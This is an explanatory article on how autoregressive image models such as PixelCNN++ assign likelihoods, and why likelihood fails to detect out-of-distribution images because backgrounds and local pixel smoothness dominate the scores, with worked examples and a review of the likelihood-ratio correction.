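# Local pixel dependencies and the preference of autoregressive image models for simple backgrounds and edges

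## How a pixel-by-pixel model gives an image a probability

An autoregressive image model predicts the pixels of an image one at a time, in a fixed order, each from the pixels before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the actual pixel values produces the probability of the whole image, called the image's likelihood. Engineers use likelihoods to compress images. Researchers have also tried to use them to detect images that do not belong with a model's training data. But this can fail because most of an image's probability can come from relations between neighbouring pixels, so a plain background crossed by a simple stroke can get a higher likelihood than the photographs the model learned from. Several groups reported such reversals in 2018, as Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

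Most of the experiments use PixelCNN, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, or PixelCNN++, a 2017 revision from OpenAI. Neither is a current image generator. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, have largely superseded autoregressive models for fast image synthesis, according to Tekalp's (2026) survey *Image Modeling*. Autoregressive prediction is still used in systems that handle text, images and audio as one long sequence, and some later models replace PixelCNN's convolutions with transformers. It also remains the leading approach to lossless image compression, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Autoregressive Models for Lossless Image Compression*.

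### The chain rule and maximum likelihood

Write an image as a list of pixel values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, read row by row from the top left corner. The chain rule of probability turns the probability of the whole list into a product of one-pixel predictions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The chain rule is exact for any distribution and any order of the pixels. The individual predictions are approximate because a neural network has to learn them. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) splits each colour pixel into three values, predicting red first, then green given red, then blue given both. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore becomes a sequence of 3,072 predictions.

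Training uses maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network's weights to make the average log-likelihood of the training images as high as possible. Jain, Abbeel and Pathak (2020) explain in *Locally Masked Convolution for Autoregressive Models* that this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities depart from those of the source of the images. The objective weighs every pixel equally, so a one-bit improvement on a patch of sky counts as much as a one-bit improvement on a face. Because the objective is computed only on training images, it does not directly penalise a high probability for any particular foreign image. Foreign images lose probability only because the probabilities of all possible images must sum to 1.

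In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) used maximum likelihood to fit a single bell curve to data from a mixture of several. The fitted curve gave no data point an extremely small probability, but as a result it placed a lot of probability where there were no data.

### Likelihood as compressed length

An image's likelihood also determines its file size under ideal coding: an image with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. *Adapting Diffusion Language Models for Lossless Pixel-Level Image Transmission* (2026) combines this rule with the chain rule to turn an autoregressive model into a compressor.

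Arithmetic coding, which Adler and Tang (2026) describe in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, comes close to this ideal. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it once per pixel, in proportion to the probability the model gave that pixel's value. If the model gave black a probability of 0.99 and the pixel is black, the interval keeps 99% of its width. If the model gave the next pixel's value a probability of 0.5, the interval keeps half. After the last pixel, the interval's width equals the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual pixel values, which is the image's likelihood. Identifying an interval of width w takes about log₂(1/w) binary digits. The decoder runs the same model and retraces the steps. Its predictions must match the encoder's exactly, because one wrongly decoded pixel corrupts the context for all the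 rest.

Large images take more bits than small ones, so researchers usually divide by the number of pixel values D:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

A lower score in bits per dimension means the model gives the image a higher probability. A model that treats all 256 levels of an 8-bit value as equally likely scores 8.00. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, van den Oord and colleagues reported 3.14 for PixelCNN and 3.00 for their best recurrent network. PixelCNN++ lowered this to 2.92, or about 8,970 bits for an image that takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed. A difference of only 0.01 bits per dimension adds up to about 31 bits over the image's 3,072 values, which changes its probability by a factor of nearly two billion.

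Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats, each worth 1.44 bits. Some models also treat pixel values as continuous, so their likelihood is a probability density. Adding uniform noise to the pixels makes these models comparable with discrete ones, because Theis and colleagues show that the continuous model's average log-likelihood is then a lower bound on that of a matching discrete model.

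The score depends on things that have little to do with subject matter, such as how the images were resized. When van den Oord and colleagues shrank ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, their model needed 3.86 bits per dimension, far more than on CIFAR-10. They cited ImageNet's greater variety and the method of shrinking. The makers of CIFAR-10 had most likely used a different algorithm that left the images blurrier, and neighbouring pixels in a blurry image are more alike and easier to predict.

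### Masked convolutions and the receptive field

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes an output at each position from the pixels under the grid. An ordinary filter would cover the pixel the network has to predict, so the network could copy it. PixelCNN therefore masks its filters by setting to zero every weight that would apply to the current pixel or a later one. In a 5-by-5 first-layer filter on a greyscale image, ten weights lie in the two rows above the current pixel and two lie to its left, so 12 of the 25 remain. From the second layer on, the mask also includes the centre position, because the features there are computed without the pixel's own value.

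The network can evaluate the likelihood of a finished image quickly because every pixel is already known, so it can compute all its predictions in one parallel pass. Generation is slower because each new pixel has to go back in as input before the network can predict the next.

The receptive field of a prediction is the set of earlier pixels that can influence it. Each masked 3-by-3 layer extends the field by one pixel in every permitted direction, so its reach grows linearly with depth. The first PixelCNN had a blind spot above and to the right of the current pixel, which could take up a quarter of the potential field. Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, removed it in their Gated PixelCNN by running two stacks of convolutions, one over the rows above and one along the current row. According to uvadlc-notebooks' *Tutorial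 12*, a teaching implementation of the Gated PixelCNN, the effective field, meaning the pixels that matter in practice, is usually much smaller than the theoretical one.

In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) measured how little context a model needs for a good score. They restricted their network so that each prediction could use only 60 pixels, a block 11 wide and 5 high above the predicted pixel and the 5 pixels to its left. Three versions of this network scored between 3.07 and 3.11 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 2.92 for the full model. Giving every pixel value equal probability would score 8 bits, so the best of these versions achieved about 97% of the full model's improvement over uniform guessing. A version of the small network with a larger field, 15 by 8, reached 3.03, equal to the Gated PixelCNN, but the images it generated had no global structure.

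### How PixelCNN++ predicts one value

The original PixelCNN gives each of the 256 possible values a separate probability. This is flexible, but the network has to learn that 128 is close to 127. The tutorial's trained model once made the value 242 a thousand times less probable than 243, though the eye can hardly tell the two apart.

PixelCNN++ uses a smooth curve instead. It treats the pixel as a continuous intensity that someone has rounded to the nearest whole number, and it describes that intensity by a mixture of K logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped curves much like Gaussians. The probability of the value x is the area under the mixture between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5:

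P(x) = Σₖ πₖ [σ((x + 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ)], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each component has a weight πₖ, a location μₖ and a scale sₖ. The location is the best guess for the pixel, and the scale is the uncertainty around that guess. Salimans and colleagues found about five components enough. With a single component, the formula gives these costs for a mid-range pixel:

| Scale s | Cost if the guess is exact | Cost if the guess is ten levels off |
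|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 bits | 27.6 bits |
| 2 | 3.0 bits | 8.2 bits |
| 20 | 6.3 bits | 6.4 bits |

A narrow scale raises the probability of the true pixel value only where the prediction is reliable, so training pushes the scale towards the real unpredictability of each spot. In a smooth region, the neighbouring pixels nearly determine the next value, so with a narrow curve each pixel adds only about one bit to the image's negative log-likelihood. In grass or gravel, even a perfect model has to spread probability over many values, so each pixel adds several bits whether or not the picture as a whole is familiar.

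Outlines fall in between. Where a dark shape may or may not continue, the model can center one component on the dark value and another on the light one. Choosing between them adds about one bit to those needed to specify the exact level.

The formula treats the two ends of the range differently, counting all the area below 0.5 for the value 0 and all the area above 254.5 for 255. A narrow component centred at 0 can then give pure black a probability close to 1, so a pure black background barely lowers the probability of the image.

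### A worked example with 784 pixels

Take a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in total, and suppose that every pixel is one of two kinds. The model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a background pixel surrounded by more background, which therefore takes −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits to encode. It assigns 0.5 to a pixel on an unpredictable edge, which takes 1 bit.

An image with 700 background pixels and 84 edge pixels takes 700 × 0.0145 + 84, or about 94 bits. One with 400 background pixels and 384 edge pixels takes about 390 bits. That is 0.12 bits per dimension for the first and 0.50 for the second, and the model assigns the first a probability about 10⁸⁹ times as high. Both images are invented, but the lower total is realistic. PixelCNN averaged 81.30 nats, or about 117 bits, per image on a black-and-white version of the MNIST handwritten digits.

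Neither total identifies what the image depicts, because the sum depends on how many pixels were easy or hard to predict, not on where they were. Eighty-four edge pixels could outline a digit, a letter from an alphabet absent from the training data, or a scratch on a lens.

Content can still affect the total through the individual predictions. Suppose a stroke bends in a way that no training digit does, and a good model gives each of ten pixels at the bend a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Each pixel then takes 3.3 bits instead of 1, so the strange shape adds 23 bits. But the busier image takes 296 bits more than the plain one. A model can therefore give low probabilities to the pixels that make a shape odd and still give the whole image a far higher likelihood than a familiar but intricate one.

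Experiments with real models point to a similar imbalance. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension for a 32-by-32 image. When van den Oord and colleagues gave their Gated PixelCNN the class, the likelihoods hardly changed, although the generated pictures looked much better. With PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, the class label worsened the score slightly, from 2.92 to 2.94 bits per dimension, which its developers attributed to overfitting.

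Theis and colleagues imagine a mixture that samples from a good model 1% of the time and produces pure noise the other 99%. The log-likelihood this mixture gives any image is still at most 4.61 nats below the good model's, a small gap given that the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands of nats.

### The datasets and the detection test

Five image collections recur in the experiments:

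- MNIST: 70,000 handwritten digits, light strokes on black, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: clothes, shoes and bags from a retailer's catalogue, in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, at 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers: colour crops of digits from house fronts, also at 32 by 32.
- CelebA: about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers usually shrink for these tests.

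Image collections differ widely in how many bits they take to encode. For greyscale MNIST, Jain and colleagues list models between 0.65 and 0.88 bits per dimension, while the best CIFAR-10 scores are near 2.9. Each of these figures comes from a model trained on the same collection it was tested on, so they do not show how a model trained on one collection scores images from another.

To test detection, a researcher trains a model on one collection of images, then mixes unseen images from that collection (in-distribution) with images from a different one (out-of-distribution). Every image gets a score, such as its log-likelihood, and those with low scores are classified as out-of-distribution. Ren and colleagues used two pairings common in this literature. They trained on Fashion-MNIST and used MNIST as the out-of-distribution set, and did the same with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They drew equal numbers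 of test images from each dataset in a pair.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one. Suppose two in-distribution images have log-likelihoods of −90 and −120 bits, and two out-of-distribution images have −100 and −150. The in-distribution image scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In a test on bacterial DNA instead of images, Ren and colleagues got 0.626 from raw likelihood, which is better than chance but too weak to be useful. A value well below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order, with out-of-distribution images tending to score higher.

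*The Signal in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detection, lists likelihood as an unreliable way to detect strange images, although it seems that an image with low probability under a trained model should be a strange one. The paper cites two kinds of explanation. One is that low-level features common to many datasets dominate the score. The other is that familiar images need not have the highest probability, and should instead lie in the typical set, the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average for their source.

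The two explanations raise separate questions. The first is how much of the likelihood comes from flat areas, edges and neighbouring pixels, and how much comes from anything a person would call content. The second is whether a high likelihood shows that an image is typical in the everyday sense of resembling the usual members of a collection.

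## Trained on clothing, the model prefers handwritten digits

Fashion-MNIST and MNIST are a good pair for studying backgrounds because both show light objects on black, but the objects have little in common. Ren and colleagues trained a small PixelCNN++ on the clothing, with 32 filters per layer and a single logistic distribution per pixel, and computed the likelihoods of unseen clothing and of digits. The clothing averaged 2.92 bits per dimension and the digits 1.64, or about 2,290 and 1,290 bits per 784-pixel image. The AUROC was 0.091, so the digit had the higher likelihood in 91% of random pairings of a digit with an item of clothing. Nalisnick and colleagues had reported this reversal in 2018, and Ren and colleagues looked for its cause in the background.

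Each image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of zero-valued, or pure black, pixels, so a straight-line fit on the share of black accounts for about 72% of the variation in log-likelihood. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, since an image with more black also has less fabric, fewer folds and usually a shorter outline. In heat maps of the log-probability of every pixel, for 16 items of clothing and 16 digits, the highest values in both sets were in the background. A log-probability is never above zero, so these high values mean that the background pixels lowered each image's total very little.

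The images with the highest likelihoods fit the same explanation. They were mostly sandals among the clothing images and mostly 1s among the digits, and both leave a large part of the frame black.

### Why black beside black costs so little

In Fashion-MNIST, a pixel with only black above it and to its left is usually black too, and training rewards the network for predicting this. The same rule holds in MNIST. Since the value 0 takes the whole lower tail of the logistic curve, its probability with one component is

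P(0) = σ((0.5 − μ)/s)

The location μ can lie below zero, where no pixel value exists, and P(0) approaches 1 as μ decreases. With μ = −5 and s = 1, a black pixel takes 0.006 bits to encode. A mid-grey pixel takes 2.03 bits at the same scale, even when μ exactly matches its value. For 600 pixels, the totals are 3.5 bits for black and about 1,200 for grey. Salimans and colleagues regarded the extra probability at the ends of the range as an advantage, since real images contain many pixels with those values. In CIFAR-10, for example, the value 255 is much more common than the values just below it.

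Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Shaken, and Stirred*, measured separately how far a network's best guesses missed the true pixel values and how narrow its predicted scales were. They trained a PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, with five components per pixel and the images enlarged to 32 by 32, and again the digits got higher likelihoods than the clothing. Their appendix shows that the errors were marginally larger on digits, but the predicted scales were markedly narrower, which outweighed the larger errors. They attribute the narrow scales to the black background. Their main text, however, describes the result as similar to one for colour photographs, where the foreign images had both smaller errors and narrower scales.

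An image with larger average error can still be more probable, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 pixels of fabric each miss the predicted value by ten levels, at a scale of 20. Encoding them takes about 640 bits. Suppose another image has 90 black pixels that take 0.006 bits each and ten stroke pixels that miss by 110 levels, also at a scale of 20. Its average error is 11 levels instead of ten, but encoding it takes only about 123 bits.

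The digits' unfamiliarity does lower their likelihood. A formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on, makes it possible to estimate by how much. The average cost of images from a source Q, under a model trained on something else, is

average cost = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ model)

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, the fewest bits per image that any model could achieve on average. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the extra bits per image that result from using the wrong model. The best greyscale MNIST model that Jain and colleagues list uses 0.65 bits per dimension, so the entropy of the digits is at most roughly that. The clothing model uses 1.64 on the same digits, so at least 0.99 bits per dimension, or about 780 bits per image, must come from the mismatch. The digits still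 take about 1,000 fewer bits per image than clothing, because clothing is so much harder to predict. If the two collections were equally simple, a mismatch of 780 bits would be enough to make the model clearly favour clothing.

Kim and Yoon's own experiments use normalizing flows, which compute likelihoods by reversibly transforming an image into simple noise. They conclude that entropy affects the ranking more than content does. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports that background pixels also strongly affect a diffusion model's likelihood estimates, so the problem extends beyond pixel-by-pixel prediction.

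### Dividing out the background

Ren and colleagues proposed a correction. They treat every pixel as either background or "semantic", meaning part of a pattern specific to the training collection, and assume that the two parts arise independently:

p(x) = p × p(semantic)

The second factor is the one that should reveal a foreign image. It is hard to compute directly, because nothing in the data marks which pixels belong to which part. So Ren and colleagues trained a second PixelCNN++ of the same design on spoiled copies of the clothing images. Each pixel had a fixed chance, the noise rate, of receiving a random value between 0 and 255. Enough noise should break up collars and sleeves while leaving the general statistics of the background for the second model to learn. The new score is the log-likelihood ratio of the two models:

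LLR(x) = log p₁(x) − log p₂(x)

p₁ is the model trained on clean clothing and p₂ the one trained on noisy clothing. If both give a black background pixel a probability of 0.99, it adds nothing to the ratio. If p₁ gives a pixel on a sleeve 0.2 and p₂ gives it 0.05, the pixel adds two bits. A pixel on a digit's stroke adds nothing if both models give it the same low probability. Clothing should therefore score above zero and digits close to zero.

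As expected, the ratios for digits clustered tightly around zero, and those for clothing were mostly positive. In one run, using the ratio instead of raw likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996. Over ten runs with different random starts, the average AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.973 with noise alone, and to 0.994 when the second model also had a penalty on large weights. The same procedure raised the average for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931.

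In heat maps of the ratio, the high values moved from the background to the object. The ranking of the clothing also changed, with typical shirts and bags that stood out against the background now scoring highest, and striped dresses and sandals with high ropes scoring lowest. This looks more like a ranking by how typical an item is. But size may also play a part, because a shirt has many more object pixels than a sandal and each can add to the ratio.

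### Testing the assumptions

Background and foreground are not independent in clothing images. For example, the legs of a pair of trousers determine the shape of the black gap between them. This does little harm for an autoregressive model, because the chain rule already writes the log-likelihood as a sum over pixels, and the terms can be split into background and foreground whether or not the two depend on each other. The background terms cancel as long as both models give each background pixel the same probability in its context.

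That condition is harder to meet because random noise also alters the background. At a noise rate of 0.3, the value Ren and colleagues chose most often for clothing, a pixel that was black in the clean image stays black in only about 70% of the noisy copies. A second model that fitted the noisy images perfectly would give black a probability of about 0.70, where the first gives nearly 1. Each black pixel would then add half a bit to the ratio instead of nothing, and 600 of them would add about 300 bits, again favouring the blacker image.

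Yet the digits' ratios clustered around zero. Perhaps the second model did not fit the noisy images that closely. Or perhaps the ratio's losses on the strokes offset its gains on the background, since a model trained on noise gives surprising pixel values more probability than one trained on clean images. The heat maps support the first explanation, because the ratio stands out mainly on the object. In either case, the cancellation depends on how the second model trains, and the derivation does not guarantee it.

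Noise also leaves some of the clothing intact. At a rate of 0.1, nine pixels in ten keep their values, and the outline of a coat is still easy to see. The second model can therefore learn coats too, and the ratio then cancels some of the information about clothing that it should keep.

Ren and colleagues' results depended heavily on the tuning settings. They tried noise rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with three strengths of weight penalty, and picked the combination that best separated clothing from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. In one run, the AUROC against these letters ranged from 0.358, at the lowest noise rate with no penalty, to 0.798. At 0.358, the ratio still ranked the letters above the clothing more often than not. Even the best setting separated letters from clothing much less well than it separated digits, so the AUROC of 0.996 for digits is partly due to the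 choice of MNIST as the test set.

The correction remained useful under less favourable conditions. When Ren and colleagues tuned it without letters, using clothing images with 2% of their pixels randomised as the practice outliers, it reached 0.958 against digits. Rescaling the input pixel values and training for much longer gave 0.936. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, object that the method requires choosing two settings and that both models must capture the background equally well.

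Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, doubt that the split between background and semantics can be learned in practice, but they defend the ratio using the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma covers tests that decide which of two known distributions produced an observation. Among those with the same false alarm rate, the test based on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest outliers. On this reading, the noisy clothing stands in for the unknown outliers, and justifying the ratio requires no theory of backgrounds.

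The lemma guarantees the best test only if the stand-in has the same distribution as the real outliers, and noisy coats are not much like digits. A comparison by Ren and colleagues suggests that this mismatch matters. They trained a classifier to tell clean clothing from noisy clothing. With equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier's log-odds would equal the log-likelihood ratio between the two sources. But when tested on digits, the classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier used noise rates of at most 0.1. Still, digits lie outside both sets of training images, where two methods with the same theoretical target can give very different answers. The ratio's success on digits must depend partly on how PixelCNN++ extends its predictions to unfamiliar images, which the lemma does not cover.

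### The ratio with other networks

Two later groups ran the method on networks of their own. Umapathi and colleagues used their PixelCNN++, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, used a variational autoencoder, a model that squeezes an image into a short code and estimates its likelihood from the reconstruction. The AUROCs of the ratio were:

| Source and model | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
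|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Umapathi and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, variational autoencoder | 0.961 | 0.298 |

Umapathi and colleagues suggest that Ren's team got better results because it used a more complex network, and conclude that the ratio's success depends on architecture. The details of the networks only partly support this. On colour images, Ren's network was much larger, with 160 filters per layer against Umapathi's 64, yet the two teams' scores are close. On greyscale images, both networks had 32 filters and Umapathi's had more levels and more logistic components, yet the gap in scores is wide. If complexity were the main cause, one would expect a wider gap on colour images than on greyscale.

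The noise rate is at least as likely a cause. Umapathi and colleagues used 0.1 for greyscale images and 0.3 for colour, and say they followed the original recommendation. But Ren and colleagues' tuning had mostly selected the reverse, 0.3 for clothing and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. In the tuning run against letters, with no weight penalty, lowering the rate from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.358. The 0.958 against digits did come from a model with a rate of 0.1, but that model also had a strong weight penalty, which Umapathi and colleagues do not mention using. Rerunning their network with the original settings would show how much of the gap is due to architecture.

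Results from the variational autoencoder are better evidence that the type of model matters. With this model, the ratio raised the AUROC for clothing against digits from 0.235 to 0.961, almost as high as in the original experiment. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose only from 0.249 to 0.298, so the foreign images still ranked higher most of the time. The ratio can also slightly lower the AUROC where raw likelihood already works, as it did when Li's team trained on SVHN and treated CIFAR-10 as foreign (from 0.999 to 0.979).

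### Comparing simulated galaxies with real ones

Astronomers have used a version of the method with a more carefully chosen second model. In *A deep learning approach to test the small-scale galaxy morphology* (2020), Zanisi, Huertas-Company and colleagues asked how closely the galaxies in cosmological simulations resemble real ones. They trained one PixelCNN++ on about 32,000 images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They trained the second on images of smooth blobs with the same brightness, size and shape as those galaxies, set in real patches of sky from the survey. They computed the blobs from a standard formula for how a galaxy's light fades from its centre. Because both models trained on realistic sky, this approach avoids the problem that random noise creates for black backgrounds.

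Raw likelihood failed here as it had with clothing, because the model trained on real galaxies tended to give the smooth blobs higher likelihoods than the real galaxies. It gave high likelihoods to small, smooth objects and low ones to large galaxies with complex structure. In a pixel-by-pixel breakdown, the empty sky contributed most to a high likelihood.

The average log-ratios fell in the expected order, with real galaxies highest and the blobs lowest. Of the three simulations, TNG50 came closest to the real galaxies, at about 50 below their average. TNG100 was 69 below and the older Illustris 81 below. TNG100 and Illustris have similar resolution but model the physics differently, so Zanisi and colleagues attribute TNG100's improvement over Illustris to its newer physics, and TNG50's further improvement to its finer resolution.

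They also derive what the average ratio measures for any collection q of test images:

average LLR = KL(q ‖ blob model) − KL(q ‖ galaxy model)

The entropy of q contributes equally to both models' average log-likelihoods, so it cancels. This removes the term that gave the digits their advantage over clothing, and the derivation doesn't require dividing pixels into background and object. The result is the difference between two distances, and it is positive when the test images are closer to the model of real galaxies than to the model of blobs.

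The score is less reliable for a single image. In one simulated example, the sky contributed almost nothing to the ratio, as intended, but a bright star in the same patch of sky lowered the ratio along the star's edges and spikes. Zanisi and colleagues therefore compare only averages over many galaxies. Averages can also mislead, because a simulation that produced endless copies of one perfectly realistic galaxy would score very well, though no real population of galaxies is that uniform.

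## Trained on everyday objects, the model prefers house numbers

Models trained on colour photographs show the same reversal, even though these photographs rarely have a pure black background. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihoods of house numbers from SVHN. Most of their results come from Glow, a normalizing flow from OpenAI. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, so an average house number took about 3,300 fewer bits than an average photograph. The likelihoods of house numbers were systematically higher, so the gap did not come from a few extreme images.

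A Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.06 bits per dimension for unseen house numbers. The model trained on photographs needed only 16% more, although its training data contained no house numbers. The difference was larger in greyscale, where a Glow trained on clothing needed 45% more bits for digits than one trained on digits. A better model of SVHN might need fewer than 2.06 bits, which would raise the 16%. Still, a model seems to learn most of what it needs to predict the pixels of house numbers from photographs of other things.

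The reversal also appeared with other models and datasets. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow trained on CelebA ranked faces below house numbers, and Glow trained on ImageNet ranked ImageNet photographs slightly below CIFAR-10 photographs and far below house numbers. House numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training on CIFAR-10, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

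When Glow was trained on SVHN instead, it gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as one would expect. Nalisnick and colleagues showed this only for Glow, but *The Signal in the Noise* found the same asymmetry in 2026 with a flow-matching model, a newer kind of flow. The AUROC of its likelihood was 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the foreign one, and 0.980 with the roles swapped. Photographs are both unfamiliar to a model trained on house numbers and harder to predict, so both effects lower their likelihood, whereas the two effects opposed each other with clothing and digits. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CelebA faces as the foreign images, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

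In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than it gave CIFAR-10 images.

### Means, variances and curvature

Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probability of the noise that the image maps to and a volume term, which measures how much the mapping stretches the space around the image. House numbers mapped to slightly less probable noise than photographs did, but their volume term was much higher. To find out whether this term caused the reversal, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, and house numbers still received higher likelihoods than photographs.

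This constant-volume version is simple enough for an approximate analysis. Let p* be the source of the training images, q the foreign source, and x₀ a point near the middle of the data. Near x₀, a second-order Taylor expansion replaces the log-likelihood with a constant, a slope and a curvature. Averaging the expansion over each source and subtracting removes the constant. If both sources also have x₀ as their mean, the slope term disappears, leaving

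E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

The matrices Σ_q and Σ_p* contain the variances and covariances of the pixel values, and ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature of the log-likelihood at x₀. If the log-likelihood falls in every direction from x₀, the curvature is negative, and the source whose images are closer to x₀ has the higher average log-likelihood.

For constant-volume Glow, the formula simplifies further if one ignores the covariances between different pixel values. Inserting the measured variances gives a predicted advantage for SVHN of

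(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise distribution, and the three α's, one for each colour channel, depend on the network's weights. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's, summed over all pixel positions, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the first channel, this means that pixels typically deviate from the mean by about 63 brightness levels in CIFAR-10 and 56 in SVHN. The α's are squared and so cannot make the result negative, which means the formula predicts an advantage for house numbers for practically any weights that training might produce. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

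According to the analysis, shrinking the variance of any image collection should raise its likelihood. In a test, pulling pixel values towards the mid-grey value of 128 raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Similarly, in *The Signal in the Noise*, a model trained on CIFAR-10 usually gave reduced-contrast CIFAR-10 photographs higher likelihoods than unaltered ones, so likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.19 for telling them apart.

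But greying an image also shrinks every difference between neighbouring pixels. A model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours would produce the same result, even if the overall variance had no effect. In the same 2026 experiments, Gaussian blur, which mainly smooths out differences between neighbours, gave an AUROC of 0.20, about the same as reduced contrast.

### Why variance is not enough

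The second-order analysis rests on several approximations. The means of the two datasets are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 brightness levels at some pixel positions. The expansion is accurate only near x₀, and a sharp photograph is far from the average of thousands of photographs. The final formula also applies only to constant-volume flows, so it cannot explain why PixelCNN shows the same reversal. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) calls the assumptions strong and notes that low-variance images with the right mean can have completely different content.

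Ignoring covariances is the formula's most serious simplification, because it removes the relations between neighbouring pixels. Scrambling the pixels of every house-number image by the same fixed rule would leave the summed variances unchanged, so the formula would still predict the same advantage over photographs. But a pixel's neighbours would no longer give much indication of its value, and an autoregressive model trained on photographs would need far more bits to encode the scrambled images.

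Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) similarly separated variance from local smoothness in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They added faint random noise to the SVHN house numbers and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised the variance of the pixel values only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the noisy house numbers now had lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the small change in pixel variance implies that this was its standard deviation, or about 1.6 of the 256 brightness levels.

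The PixelCNN++ formula shows how such faint noise can have so large an effect. At a scale of 0.5, a pixel value two levels away from the best guess takes 4.6 bits to encode, compared with 1.1 for the best guess itself. Under Glow, house numbers led by only 1.07 bits per dimension, so a moderate loss of precision across the image is enough to reverse the ranking. The advantage therefore depends on neighbouring pixels agreeing to within a level or two, and the overall variance hardly reflects that agreement.

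### Smaller errors and narrower scales

In a 2023 study of PixelCNN++, Umapathi and colleagues examined individual pixel predictions to find the source of the house numbers' advantage. A model trained on CIFAR-10 made smaller errors and predicted narrower scales on house numbers than on unseen photographs. In the greyscale case, the digits had narrower scales but not smaller errors.

A smaller error and a smaller scale can together account for a large gap. When the scale covers several brightness levels, the probability of a pixel value is roughly a function of the ratio of error to scale, divided by the scale. If the error and the scale both halve, their ratio stays the same and the probability doubles, which saves one bit. So if both were about half as large for the colours of house numbers as for those of photographs, this alone would produce a gap of about the size that Glow showed.

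The model can assign high probability to an unfamiliar kind of image because of the local patterns it has learned. A house number usually has a fairly uniform background and a digit with clear edges. CIFAR-10 has no house-number class, but it has many ship hulls, truck doors and patches of sky. From these, a network can learn that flat areas usually stay flat and that an edge visible in the rows above will probably continue in the same direction. Both rules also apply to house numbers, since they don't depend on which object is shown.

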